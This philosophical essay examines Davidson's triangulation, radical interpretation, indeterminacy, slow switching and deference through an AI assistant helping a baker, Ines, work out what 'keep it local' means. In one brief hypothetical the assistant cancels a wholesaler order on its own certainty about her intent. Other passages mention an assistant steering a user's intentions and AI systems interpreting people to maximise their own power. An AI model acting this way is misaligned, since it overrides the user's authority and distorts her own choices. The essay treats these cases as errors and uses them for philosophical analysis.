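If a creature could have intentions without the idea of error, it would matter less where that idea comes from. Ludwig discusses an example by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a squirrel and barks at the wrong tree. We would normally say that the dog wants to catch the squirrel and wrongly thinks it is up that tree, and we have no better way of predicting what the dog will do next. Davidson doubted that a dog's behaviour was rich enough to support the distinctions that our words make. Ludwig replies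 with Davidson's own comparison to temperature, which we can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit without either being the only correct scale. Likewise, several human concepts may describe the dog's thought equally well because the dog's own concepts are coarser than ours, but this doesn't imply that it has no thoughts.

Montminy proposes a correspondingly lower standard for belief. A creature might count as having beliefs if it tends to change how it represents its surroundings when the evidence changes, even if it has no idea that it could be wrong. He thinks Davidson's point about surprise fails for the same reason. It is plausible that anything with beliefs can be startled when they change, but not that it must be able to think about its earlier beliefs.

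Some animal behaviour is harder to dismiss than that of the honey-loving bird to which Davidson denied intentions. Researchers have seen bonobos use gestures, calls and looks to get partners who had stopped grooming or playing to start again. The bonobos may or may not have the idea of failure that Davidson found missing in the bird, but they at least act to remedy a failure.

Human infants begin to triangulate before they can talk. Briscoe quotes the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who reports that at around nine to twelve months babies start to look where adults are looking, play with an adult and an object together, and copy what adults do with things. Briscoe calls this "proto-triangulation", since only one of the parties needs a language. He accepts that children probably couldn't learn to speak without it. But Davidson's claim was about what thought is, not how children develop, so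 evidence about learning can't establish it.

But such evidence can count against him. A baby who looks where her father is looking and then copies what he does with a spoon seems to be acting on purpose well before she can say anything about it. Briscoe also argues that communication can't be what first makes thought possible, because it presupposes thought. When two people knowingly attend to the same thing, each has a belief about what the other is aware of, and a speaker intends the listener to understand what she means. Davidson and Verheggen can reply that they never claimed communication came first, only that thought and communication can't exist without each other. But the baby seems to have some thoughts before she has any language. In *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, Bar-On looks for a middle position in expressive communication, which animals and children who can't yet speak are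 capable of.

Even if dogs and babies have intentions, they can't have Ines's, because intending to buy flour from nearby suppliers rather than a national wholesaler requires something like language. But Ines already had a language when she met the assistant, so it doesn't follow that she needed anyone else to settle what she intended to do.

### Adding experience to the triangle

Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, accepts the triangle but thinks Davidson never explains how triangulating puts a learner and a teacher in a position to think and speak, because Davidson says almost nothing about what the situation is like for either of them. Smith proposes treating them as having experiences and attending together to the same object. He reports that he discussed the idea with Davidson and "never budged" him.

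According to Smith, the child hears a sound while she and her parent are both attending to the same object, and she can check where her parent is looking. She gives the sound a meaning when it becomes attached to her experience of the object and can later bring that experience back to mind. At first she assumes that everyone else means the same by it, and she can be surprised that some people don't understand her words at all. Smith compares this with seeing someone turn to look at something. You can't have their experience, but you can look in the same direction and take what you see to be what they see. Similarly, we begin by using our own understanding of words to understand other people.

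This is a much better description of how children learn words than talk of similar responses. Smith cites work by the psychologist Dare Baldwin as evidence that infants securely attach meanings to words only when they share attention with someone. But it faces a problem as a defence of Davidson's strongest claim. If experience alone could direct the child's thought at the table, she wouldn't need her parent for that purpose. If it can't, as Montminy's brain in a vat suggests, then shared attention must direct her thought, and Briscoe has argued that fully shared attention already involves thought.

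The proposal does change what each party contributes. Davidson held that what the teacher means by a word is irrelevant to what it comes to mean for the child. Smith thinks that the child's meaning depends heavily on what is in the teacher's mind, but that the child is the one who gives the sound its meaning. So when Ines tells the assistant that she wants to "keep it local", the words should already mean something to her, unless her own understanding of them leaves open what they mean.

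### Three conclusions of different strengths

Davidson's strongest conclusion was that nobody could have thoughts without other people. The appeal to common causes doesn't support this by itself, so the conclusion now depends on Verheggen's claim that only people who can disagree with each other could have the idea of error. Nobody has refuted that claim, but her critics have given good reasons to doubt it.

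Who is right matters little to the bakery case, because if everyone needs to have triangulated with somebody, Ines did so as a small child. Verheggen says that a person could even mean *table* by "table" without ever having triangulated on tables, provided that she had fixed the meanings of some of her other words with someone. So the strongest conclusion could be true without the assistant having any part in Ines's intentions. The question would matter more for a child who had only ever had a machine for company.

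A more modest conclusion is that other people help to settle what *some* of our thoughts are about. The lifelong Crusoe is no objection to this, since a person who could have had thoughts alone may still have some that depend on other people. Briscoe points out that someone can believe that a speaker's social surroundings partly fix what certain words mean without believing that thought in general requires communication. Davidson's example of a learner who asks what a cormorant is and Smith's account of how a child and a parent fix meanings together both support the modest conclusion, but only for cases like their own. Applying it to an adult with a plan requires showing that her existing thoughts left something open and that the other party did more than persuade her to fill the gap.

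This is the conclusion that matters for Ines, because in her first week both A and B fitted everything she said and did. If the next eighteen months settled which of them she intended, the assistant may have helped to settle it, but it couldn't have done so without her. Verheggen, who gives other people a larger role than any of Davidson's critics do, insists that a speaker must herself distinguish correct from incorrect uses of her words.

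The weakest conclusion is that other people merely help us to find out what we think. Montminy's arguments favour this conclusion, and so does Ludwig's suggestion that Davidson could keep almost everything he wanted if he required only the ability to communicate. Montminy compares thoughts with colours. Perhaps a surface is red only if normal observers would judge it to be red, but it can be red even if nobody has ever looked at it. On this view, the assistant is like someone who looks at the surface. It could discover what Ines intended, misunderstand her or talk her into intending something else, but its interpretation would never help to constitute her intention. Developers could then treat a user's intention as something for the system to find out, although they would still have to worry about the system changing it.

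## Does the content depend on who is doing the interpreting?

Someone who listens to Ines might contribute to her intention through the interpreter's role, which is to fill the second creature's place in Davidson's triangle by being there and responding, or through the interpreter's verdict, which is an opinion about what she means. A surveyor's colleague can supply the second sighting of a church tower, but the colleague's guess at the distance doesn't affect where the tower is. Similarly, a speaker might need somebody in the role even if that person's verdicts had no authority.

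Davidson thought that someone must fill the role, but he didn't think that whoever fills it decides what the speaker means. The teacher in his fake-cow example helped to give the child's word a meaning while being wrong about what that meaning was. He thinks adults' understanding of each other is fallible too. If he tells you that the Koh-i-Noor diamond is a crown jewel, you probably understand him, but you are relying on evidence and inference, and your understanding is "a hypothesis". When speaker and interpreter disagree, he presumes that the speaker is right, because nobody could interpret a person who was generally mistaken about what his own words meant. He also holds that a belief about someone else's mind, like a belief about the weather, is true or false whatever anyone believes. So the assistant can be wrong about Ines, just as it can be wrong about the price of flour.

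### Two scales for one temperature

The verdict might still matter if the facts about Ines left more than one interpretation open. Davidson accepted the indeterminacy of interpretation, the thesis that several interpretations can fit all possible evidence about a speaker equally well. That evidence includes how the speaker would answer questions nobody has asked. If even this leaves more than one interpretation, it may seem that the interpreter has to choose between them.

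Davidson replied with a comparison to measurement. Suppose one thermometer in the bakery shows 20 degrees Celsius and another shows 68 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, since 20 times 1.8, plus 32, is 68. Converting also shows which statements are only about the scale. If the yard is at 10 degrees Celsius, the bakery's reading is twice the yard's in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 68 and 50. The bakery is warmer than the yard on both scales. Only what stays true after conversion is a fact about the temperature, and choosing a scale doesn't change the temperature.

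On Davidson's view, an interpreter uses sentences to describe what a speaker means, much as we use numbers to describe temperature. In his example, one interpretation takes "Rome" to refer to Rome and "is a city in Italy" to apply to Italian cities. Another takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and the predicate to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true on the first interpretation exactly when it is true on the second. Someone who combined the name from one interpretation with the predicate from the other would get a falsehood, as would someone who read 68 off a Fahrenheit thermometer and reported it as 68 degrees Celsius.

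Suppose two interpreters of Ines use different words. The assistant notes that she intends to buy within a fifty-kilometre radius, and her friend says that she intends to buy from the neighbours. If the friend counts as neighbours exactly the farms and mills within that radius, we can convert one report into the other, and the interpreters don't disagree about anything. They would agree on which purchases carry out her intention and on what she should do next if the mill closed.

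We can't convert A (staying a one-neighbourhood shop) into B (buying from nearby suppliers) like this, because a second shop would defeat only A. Both interpretations fitted Ines's first week, but this isn't yet indeterminacy in Davidson's sense, because there was plenty of possible evidence that nobody had collected. If she would have answered at once that a second shop would spoil the plan, she intended A and nobody had found out. If she would have shrugged, she had probably not decided, in which case she intended neither, and an interpreter who confidently chose one would have been wrong.

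Davidson's example of colours is harder to treat as a matter of notation. He found that he regularly called some things green that other people called blue. He might have been wrong about their colour, or he might have used the two words slightly differently from everyone else. He thought there might be no way to decide, although some of his remarks would be false on one account and true on the other. Similarly, Ines might insist that a mill seventy kilometres away is local when most people in town would say it isn't. Either she uses the word more broadly than they do and has carried out her intention by buying there, or she uses it as they do and has failed without realising it. An interpreter can compensate for choosing one account by adjusting what he says about her other beliefs, but whether she has succeeded seems to be more than a choice of scale. Even so, if nothing about Ines favours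 either account, the interpreter doesn't make one truer by choosing it.

### Whose standards of rationality?

Davidson admits that his comparison with measurement fails in an important respect. Two people can agree about how numbers work before they measure anything, but they can't agree beforehand on how to understand the sentences they will use to interpret others, because they would already have to interpret each other to do so. He concludes that "mutual interpretation provides the only standard we have", and says elsewhere that there is no final court of appeal beyond our own standards of rationality.

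Charity requires the interpreter to find the speaker reasonable, and she can judge this only by her own sense of what is reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that three charitable people with different desires, beliefs and evidence will interpret the same person in three different ways.

Suppose Ines pays the mill more than the wholesaler charged for similar flour. The wholesaler's salesman thinks that no sensible person pays extra for nothing, so he concludes that she intends to attract customers with a sign about local flour. A farmer nearby thinks that buying from one's neighbours is worth some money in itself, so he concludes that she intends only to buy from a neighbour. Each is being charitable by his own standards. But their interpretations differ in more than notation, because they lead to different predictions. If customers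 stopped caring where the flour came from, the salesman would expect her to go back to the wholesaler and the farmer would not. They could settle the disagreement by waiting to see what she does or by asking her.

If she stays with the mill, the salesman can decide that she is foolish, or he can admit that people may reasonably want something he had not thought worth wanting. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* makes a similar point about standards of rationality in general. Interpreters who try to make sense of someone open themselves to the possibility that the other person's standards, or even their logic, are better than their own. So interpreters can start with only their own standards and still learn that those standards were too narrow.

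It would be more troubling if two interpreters disagreed and nothing Ines could do would show which of them was right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this could happen because two ways of attributing beliefs to a person might differ substantially, and even lead to different predictions, without anything establishing which gave the person's real beliefs. Davidson answered that a list of someone's beliefs and desires yields no predictions until we add a psychological theory, so different predictions don't prove that the lists conflict. This is a fair reply to the point about prediction, but it doesn't rule out a conflict between two lists that no evidence would resolve.

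### An interpreter who knows everything

One way to find out whether such conflicts are possible is to imagine an interpreter who has all the possible evidence. The American philosopher David Lewis did this in 1974, in a reply to Davidson. He imagined starting with complete knowledge of a man named Karl as a physical system, and asked how we could get from there to what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with Davidson's version, in which the interpreter has only behaviour to go on. That description is slightly too narrow, since Davidson's interpreter also observes the circumstances that prompt people's remarks, but she can't look inside anyone's head. According to the philosopher Kathrin Glüer, Davidson restricted her evidence in this way because people communicate what they mean, so what they mean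 must be something that an ordinary listener could know.

Neither interpreter has to exist. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about Karl, which nobody has ever known about a person, and Lewis used him to ask which facts make it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another. Triangulation does require an actual creature in the role of interpreter, but it doesn't require anyone to reach the correct interpretation.

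Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that even Lewis's interpreter would fail. They assume that a person, Karla, has definite beliefs and desires, and ask whether the interpreter could work these out from the physical facts and principles such as charity. They think the interpreter's best hope is decision theory, which treats a rational person's preferences as depending on how likely she thinks various outcomes are and how much she wants them. Davidson and Lewis both drew on Richard Jeffrey's version. But in Jeffrey's theory, preferences fix only the product of probability and value, so the interpreter can't tell how much of a preference comes from each.

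Ines's second shop gives an easy example. Set the scale so that news she doesn't care about has a value of 0.

| | Chance that the shop succeeds | Value of success | Value of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.4 | 3 | −2 |
| Second interpretation | 0.6 | 2 | −3 |

On the first interpretation, Ines expects the shop to fail but would be delighted if it succeeded. On the second, she expects it to succeed but dreads failure. On both interpretations, the probability multiplied by the value is 1.2 for success and −1.2 for failure. We can extend the second interpretation to everything else she cares about, without changing any of her preferences, if we take each probability and value *v* from the first interpretation, multiply the probability by 1 + *v*/6 and divide the value by the same number. Something she doesn't care about, such as rain next Tuesday, keeps its probability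 of, say, 0.5. She then thinks success is less likely than rain on the first interpretation and more likely on the second.

The formula converts one description into another, much as we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the only facts are those that stay the same under conversion, there is no fact about whether Ines thinks success is more likely than rain. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find this sort of conclusion hard to accept. In their example, Karla may clearly think snow is more likely in Copenhagen than in London, but when each forecast is combined with the news that she will have a successful career, her preferences don't determine which combination she thinks is more likely. They therefore doubt that Davidson's indeterminacy is as harmless as a choice between temperature scales. Their doubt seems justified, because expecting a business to fail is very different from expecting it to succeed,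 even if a formula converts one description into the other.

They consider several ways to fill the gap and argue that none helps the interpreter. Leonard Savage's decision theory yields unique probabilities, but it requires preferences about acts that would have the same result whatever happened. Even a weakened version requires an act with the same consequence whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No real person meets this requirement. Other theories add facts about which of two things the person thinks more likely, or about her preferences between conditional statements, but the interpreter couldn't discover these without already knowing something about her mind. Every existing theory thus leaves the person's beliefs undetermined, fails to apply to ordinary people or relies on information that the interpreter can't have.

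### Does Lewis need preferences to settle everything?

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, defends Lewis, who never claimed that preferences alone determine what someone believes and desires. Lewis thought that, according to our ordinary understanding of people (folk psychology), beliefs and desires typically arise from what people perceive, change with new evidence, and lead to action. Folk psychology also limits what we can sensibly attribute to anyone. Lewis gives a basic craving for a saucer of mud as an example of an unintelligible desire.

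These further constraints help with the second shop. If Ines has seen figures showing that most second shops in the town closed within a year, and she usually adjusts her expectations to what she reads, the first interpretation is better than the second. Elliott therefore seems right that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's argument doesn't refute Lewis. He doesn't show that the constraints always leave only one interpretation, but Lewis didn't think they had to. Lewis held that when two interpretations tie for best, it is indeterminate which is true.

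The argument is harder for Davidson to answer. He too wanted the interpreter to consider how strongly one sentence supports another, which would bring in some of the same evidence. But as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reconstruct his procedure, the interpreter first infers from Karla's preferences which sentences she holds true, and only then uses charity to work out what they mean. If her preferences don't settle which sentences she holds true, the interpreter has no definite set of sentences to apply charity to.

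Lewis also gave the interpreter less importance than Davidson did. Elliott describes Lewis's principles of interpretation as a "framing device" for stating the claims of folk psychology about the mind, whereas for Davidson they seem to define what it is to have a belief or desire. Lewis thought Karl could believe himself a fool even if the best interpretation of Karl alone didn't include that belief, because Karl might be in an inner state that plays the role of that belief in people generally. He said his view resembled Davidson's, but "without his irrealism and without his emphasis on the interpreter".

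Lewis says that we should attribute attitudes that "we would deem reasonable" in someone who had lived the person's life. Elliott takes these standards of reasonableness to belong to folk psychology, and in a related passage he takes "we" to mean human beings. On this reading, the individual interpreter's own standards don't determine which attitudes to attribute. Neither the salesman nor an assistant can make a view of flour prices part of folk psychology simply by holding it.

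### Actual interpreters and their interests

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* asks more directly what an actual interpreter could contribute. It rejects the suggestion that people can only have thoughts that an ordinary observer could detect, using the example of creatures much like us that see ultraviolet light as bees do. We would need optics to discover what they see, but it would be absurd to deny that they see it because our own eyes can't. Once we allow the interpreter some science, there seems to be no principled limit on how much to allow.

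Another suggestion is that content depends on the interpreter's interests. We call the liquid in a cup tea rather than water with impurities because we care about tea, so perhaps we can interpret only those who care about the same things. The paper replies with Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion if it could speak. If a lion's interests differ from ours, the correct interpretation must respect the lion's interests. Likewise, the correct interpretation of Ines must respect hers. If the assistant's developers had built it to keep costs down, it might tend to find cheap plans in whatever she said, but this would only make it a worse interpreter.

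Robert Williams raises a further difficulty for the idea that people's beliefs depend on their interpreter's perspective. That perspective consists partly of beliefs, which would in turn depend on someone else's perspective. If Ines intended B only because the assistant took her to intend it, we would have to ask what made the assistant's state a view about B, and if we appealed to another interpreter, we would face the same question again. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* accepts some circularity in how we explain interpretation, but denies that what people think varies with the interpreter. On this account, the interpreter and the person interpreted need to share only a sensitivity to truth.

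Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, make the interpreter more important, although their subject is what the outputs of AI systems mean. They adapt an example from Timothy Williamson. Alex believes that he can read character in faces. He looks at Bea and says that she has three traits. She has none of them, but a stranger in New Zealand has all three. To make as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible, we would have to say that he was talking about the stranger. Williamson thinks we should instead maximise what Alex *knows*. Alex knows that Bea is in front of him, so he is talking about Bea. Cappelen and Dever propose that, for AI systems, we should choose the theory of content that maximises the *interpreter's* knowledge, because we attribute content to these systems in order to learn things. They add that AI systems, if they have interests, might interpret us by other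 principles, such as maximising their own knowledge or power.

On this proposal, the interpreter's interests can influence the choice of a general theory, but the interpreter doesn't decide what each output means. In their example, a lending program rates an applicant as high risk. On the theory they develop, the output is about risk because of how the programmers trained the program, so a bank clerk who thought it was about income would be wrong. Their reason for favouring the interpreter also doesn't apply to Ines. A bank uses a lending program to learn about applicants, but Ines doesn't form intentions so that her assistant can learn something.

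### An opinion that Ines never hears

Suppose that in the sixth month the assistant reclassifies Ines's plan from A to B, but the change doesn't affect anything it says or does. Davidson's interpreter would observe the same behaviour from Ines in the same circumstances, and Lewis's would have the same physical facts about her and about people in general. Neither would have any reason to interpret her differently. So a present interpreter's opinion can't by itself change what a speaker intends now.

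Even when Ines defers to the assistant, its opinion doesn't determine what she intends. If she says "order whatever you think I'd want", its opinion determines which order carries out her instruction. But she intends the assistant to use its judgment, and she intended this before it had formed any opinion about flour.

Things are different once the assistant tells her what it thinks, because she can then agree, object or start to plan around it, and many such exchanges might change what she means over time. But suppose she hasn't yet made up her mind, and the assistant cancels the wholesaler's order because it is certain that she intends B. Its certainty doesn't make the cancellation something she intended.

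## Can a new interlocutor change what an adult means and intends?

As Ines answers the assistant, what she means by "local" may gradually change, or what she plans for her bakery, or both. But she learned to speak from other people, decades before she met the assistant, and Davidson thought that this sort of history largely determines what a person's words mean, so it isn't obvious how much a newcomer could still change what she means or intends.

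### What history has already settled

Davidson's Swampman example illustrates how much recognition and meaning depend on history. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines an accidental replica of himself that goes home, seems to recognise his friends, moves into his house and appears to write articles on radical interpretation. He says the replica can't really recognise the friends, because it has never met them. In his view, it also can't mean *house* by "house", because it didn't learn the sound in circumstances that could have given it that meaning.

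Suppose the friends spend an evening with the replica and understand every remark just as they would have understood Davidson's. On his view, its words still wouldn't mean anything. If the friends can't give meaning to the words of something with no history, an assistant seems unlikely to change the meaning of words that Ines has used since childhood.

Davidson's view of how a child learns her first words supports the same conclusion. He held that even her teacher's understanding of a word doesn't determine what she comes to mean by it. It would be odd if, thirty years later, an AI assistant's understanding had more influence on what she means than her teacher's did.

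But neither example implies that the relevant history ends in childhood. In a footnote, Davidson says that an accidental or artificial origin doesn't prevent something from thinking, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a suitable history. He also says that what our words mean depends partly on the circumstances in which we learned *and used* them, and that a speaker's words get their meaning from whatever she regularly applies them to. People go on applying words all their lives, so later experience counts too, although a great deal of earlier experience usually limits its effect.

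For some words, Ines's past use is a weaker guide to meaning, so a new interlocutor has less to compete with. She has applied "house" to thousands of houses. She has also called thousands of things local, including buses, newspapers and elections, but how near something must be to count as local varies from case to case, and before she owned a bakery she may never have used the word about flour. We can infer little from her past use about whether a mill forty kilometres away is local, and even less about whether keeping a *business* local depends on where it sells or where it buys.

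### Changing surroundings without noticing

Philosophers have also asked whether new surroundings can change the meaning of words that someone already knows well. Their examples start from Twin Earth, which Hilary Putnam imagined in 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical compound that seems exactly like water. People there call it "water" too. Putnam argued that the word refers to that compound when they use it and to water when we do, even if a speaker on Earth and a speaker on Twin Earth are exact physical duplicates.

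In 1988 Tyler Burge considered someone who moves from Earth to Twin Earth. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, a secret government operative takes a man called Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep, and Oscar wakes up and carries on as usual. At first, his word "water" still refers to the liquid on Earth. But as he uses the word around the new liquid and talks about that liquid with his new neighbours, the word gradually comes to refer to it instead. Philosophers call this slow switching.

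A person's surroundings also include other people's use of words. In Paul Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), a traveller unknowingly moves back and forth between a community that uses "arthritis" as we do and one that uses it for all rheumatoid ailments. If he stays in each place long enough, he acquires the concept that people have there, which may replace his old concept or exist alongside it. If it replaced the old one and somebody asked him whether he had recently had thoughts involving a slightly different concept of arthritis, he would say no, and he would be wrong. Boghossian wanted to show how hard it is to explain our knowledge of our own thoughts if their content depends on our surroundings. The example also limits how much weight we can give to Ines's sincere reply to her old friend that she is still keeping it local, because she would be just as sincere if she had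 come to mean something else by "local".

Ines's memory might not help either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Ludlow once argued that a switch also changes the content of memories. If so, when Oscar says on Twin Earth that he loved water as a child, he is talking about a liquid he had never tasted then, and his true memory has become false. Ludlow thought this acceptable because memory is meant to inform us about the past in terms that suit our present surroundings. Burge held that memory preserves the original thought. If Ludlow's view applied to Ines, she couldn't find out what she had meant in the first week just by remembering that she had wanted to "keep it local".

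Ludlow also argued in 1995 that switches are common, because people often move between groups that use the same word differently. Different circles of philosophers use "pragmatism" for different doctrines, and British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round. An obvious reply is that these moves are usually too brief to change what anyone means. Jackman argues in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that an American doesn't change what she means by "chicory" merely by being in England. She might if she discussed chicory a lot there and stopped discussing it in North America. Ines's case is close to this, since she has discussed her plans with almost nobody but the assistant for eighteen months. However, she has presumably kept using "local" with her customers and neighbours.

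The literature doesn't establish how long a switch takes. Boghossian says only "long enough", and Jackman's example uses "a number of years". Mandik (2010) supposes that a switch takes a year on Twin Earth, then asks about Slow Earth, where everything happens a hundred times more slowly and so a switch would take a century. His example suggests that a switch depends on how much the person does in the new surroundings rather than on how many days pass. These are all thought experiments, and Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that the debate about memory has overlooked what scientists know about memory.

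Jane Heal makes a more useful proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* summarises. If we asked Oscar in his first few days on the new planet what he meant by "water", he would give a mixture of examples, such as what he bathed in last week and what is in this glass. Heal thinks the switch has happened once samples from the new planet, which he remembers and can recognise, have become his standard for what counts as water. Sanford Goldberg adds that we should normally interpret people by their current surroundings, though not if they have only just arrived.

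We could similarly ask Ines for examples of local things and see whether she now names the mill and the dairy instead of the bus and the newspaper. But Heal's proposal suits words such as "water", which apply to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples, and local things share no such nature. Ines also hasn't moved, and the town and the mills are where they were. If her word has undergone a slow switch, it must be because she has adopted the usage of those she now talks to.

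### Why Davidson rejected deference

Burge thought that the content of a person's thoughts can depend on how people around her use a word, even if she only partly understands it. Davidson rejected this view, using a mistake of his own as an example. He had long believed that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. Suppose that he and his friend Arthur, who knows better, both tell Smith that Carl has arthritis. On Burge's view, they express the same belief. But suppose Smith then passes this on to a distant doctor who is trying to diagnose Carl. If Smith said only that both men believed Carl had arthritis, he might mislead the doctor, so he would add that Davidson thinks calcium deposits must be the cause. Davidson concludes that the simple report wasn't quite right, because the two men's thoughts were different.

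Davidson concedes that Burge could call the report correct but misleading. He replies that the content of one belief depends on the content of others, so there is no simple rule for attributing a single thought. He also objects that, on Burge's view, anyone who is confused about the public meaning of a word must be equally confused about what they believe when they use it. This objection is less convincing, because Burge has an account of how we can know our own thoughts without fully understanding them. But Davidson's position is at least reasonable, and it means that Ines wouldn't come to share the assistant's meaning of "local" merely by spending eighteen months with it.

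It doesn't follow that what she means is more stable. Jackman discusses Bert, who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh until his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints. On Burge's view, Bert had the ordinary concept all along and has corrected a false belief. If the concept depended on Bert's own usage, however, he used to have a broader concept, which changed when he accepted the correction. Jackman infers that unnoticed changes of concept would be more common without deference than with it. He is arguing against individualists, who deny that content depends on a person's surroundings. Davidson was not an individualist, but this part of the argument seems to apply to him too. So if the assistant told Ines that a mill seventy kilometres away wasn't local, she might change what she meant by the word simply by agreeing, whether or not the assistant had any authority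 over it.

### Speaking in order to be understood

Davidson thought that other people affect the meaning of a speaker's words in a different way. A speaker who wants to be understood must intend her listeners to interpret her words in a certain way, and must give them the clues they need to do so. This intention, rather than the community's usage, sets the standard for correct interpretation. Listeners who interpret her differently have misunderstood her, even if they follow the dictionary exactly.

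A speaker still can't make her words mean whatever she likes. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), Davidson discusses two people who use the sentence "There's glory for you" and want it to mean "There's a nice knockdown argument for you". One is Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, talking to Alice. He admits that she can't know what he means until he tells her, so he can't intend her to understand him this way, and his words don't have that meaning. The other is the philosopher Keith Donnellan, replying to a critic who had accused him of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory of meaning. Donnellan could expect his readers to recognise the allusion and so to understand him, and Davidson thinks that his words would have the new meaning.

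Davidson describes such exchanges by distinguishing between prior and passing theories. He uses "theory" to mean a systematic way of interpreting whatever someone says, even if the person using it can't state it. A hearer's prior theory is how he is prepared in advance to interpret the speaker, and his passing theory is how he actually interprets her. A speaker's prior theory is what she believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and her passing theory is the one she intends him to use.

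Davidson's title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a play by Sheridan, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. She believes her hearer is already prepared to interpret the phrase this way, and she intends him to, so her prior and passing theories agree. His prior theory is different, because he is prepared to hear a remark about the inscriptions on tombs. That would be absurd, and "derangement" and "epitaphs" sound like "arrangement" and "epithets", so he works out what she must have meant. His passing theory now matches hers. They have communicated successfully despite starting with different prior theories, and Davidson says that on this occasion her words literally mean *a nice arrangement of epithets*.

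The hearer needn't interpret anybody else in this way, but he may be ready for Mrs Malaprop next time. Davidson thinks we make such adjustments constantly, such as when we hear a new nickname. When we order coffee from a stranger, we can only assume that he will interpret us in the standard way. With people we know, we can rely on earlier conversations. Davidson says that as two people talk, their prior theories become more alike. This doesn't require them to talk alike. Ludwig notes in *Davidson and Wittgenstein* that Davidson thought people must agree about how each of them uses words, but not that they must use words in the same way.

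In the first week, then, Ines can only expect the assistant to interpret "keep it local" in some standard way, and the standard ways include both A (staying a one-neighbourhood shop) and B (buying from nearby suppliers). Suppose that by the sixth month it has always searched within fifty kilometres when she asked for something local. When she now asks it to find local butter, she expects it to do the same and intends it to understand her that way. On Davidson's view, "local" in her request therefore means *within fifty kilometres*. The assistant has helped to bring this about by giving her good reason to expect that interpretation. If it had always searched within ten kilometres, she would have needed to say more to get butter from further away. But how it interprets a particular request doesn't determine what she meant. If a fault made it search within five hundred kilometres, it would have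 misunderstood her.

That afternoon Ines tells her old friend that she is keeping the bakery local. The friend hasn't seen her conversations with the assistant, so Ines has no good reason to expect the friend to think of a fifty-kilometre radius. She may not have noticed this, and Davidson accepts that speakers can be wrong about what their own words mean, because the meaning depends partly on the clues they have given. So she might mean something vaguer by "local" with her friend than with the assistant. Slow switching can't easily explain this, because it changes what a person means in general, whereas how she intends to be understood can vary with the listener.

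Ines's expectations of the assistant can affect which thought she expresses with a sentence, but they don't by themselves give her a new thought or plan. Similarly, Mrs Malaprop was thinking about epithets before she said anything, and her hearer didn't give her that thought by interpreting her correctly.

### Learning a new distinction

An interlocutor can also teach someone a concept. Davidson calls this "a far deeper and more interesting phenomenon" than using a new word for a concept one already has. When he discussed malapropisms, he set it aside and assumed that both parties had a mature set of concepts. But adults learn new concepts too, as in his example of the person who asks about a cormorant, and they can then make plans using those concepts.

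Suppose that in the fourth month the assistant mentions that a mill down the road may be grinding wheat from another continent. Ines wants to buy from nearby suppliers, but she has never thought about where a mill gets its wheat, so she hasn't distinguished between flour *milled* nearby and flour made from wheat *grown* nearby. Now she can ask the mills and decide whether she cares. If she decides to buy only flour made from wheat grown nearby, she has an intention with new conditions of success. A delivery from the mill down the road would have satisfied her old intention but might not satisfy this one.

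Ines already had the concepts of wheat, milling and being nearby, so she could have drawn this distinction herself. The assistant only prompted her to combine them. An interlocutor can sometimes contribute more. A miller might give her stone-ground and roller-milled flour to handle and bake with until she could tell them apart, and teach her what to call them. She would be trying to use the words as he did, so the flours he applied them to would determine what she meant by them. He would thus contribute to the content of her new concepts and of any plan she made with them.

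After learning either distinction, she could still buy the cheapest flour she could find, so neither the assistant nor the miller would have decided what she planned.

### The word and the plan

Because Ines uses the word "local" to describe her plan, it is easy to confuse a change in what the word means with a change in what she plans to do. Either can happen without the other:

| | Meaning of "local" | Plan |
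|---|---|---|
| Only the word changes | At first "in this neighbourhood", later "within fifty kilometres" | To buy from nearby suppliers throughout |
| Only the plan changes | "Connected with this area" throughout | At first to stay a one-neighbourhood shop, later to buy from nearby suppliers |

If only the word's meaning has changed, Ines would once have described the same plan differently, perhaps as buying from nearby farms. If only her plan has changed, she could truthfully have said "I want to keep it local" both before and after, and the sentence would not have shown the change. She and her friend might both accept that she had always wanted to keep it local and still disagree about what exactly she had wanted.

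We can separate the two by asking about the plan without using the word, for example by asking her whether opening a second shop across town or buying flour from the national wholesaler would spoil it. If her answers now differ from those she would have given in the first week, her plan has changed, whether or not the word's meaning has. A note from that week would be better evidence than her memory, as long as it described the plan without using the word.

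If she would have had no answers then, the assistant hasn't changed a settled plan. She may never have distinguished where the bakery sells from where it buys. The assistant treated these as separate matters when it compared mills in one conversation and worked out the cost of a second shop in another, and she may have learned to do the same. She had to separate them before she could intend to open the second shop and still keep the business local.

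## Can an AI system be the second party in the triangle?

A miller who teaches Ines to tell stone-ground flour from roller-milled flour has both in front of him and can watch what she does with them. The AI assistant that taught her to distinguish where the bakery sells from where it buys may never have had any contact with a bakery. It still helped her, but a book might have done the same. Davidson gave a special role only to someone who takes the second creature's place in the triangle, and it isn't obvious that an AI system can do that.

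The second party must group things much as the speaker does, respond to the same objects and to her responses, and share with her an understanding that they have the same thing in mind. How well an AI system meets these conditions depends heavily on whether it only exchanges text, also has a camera, or can act.

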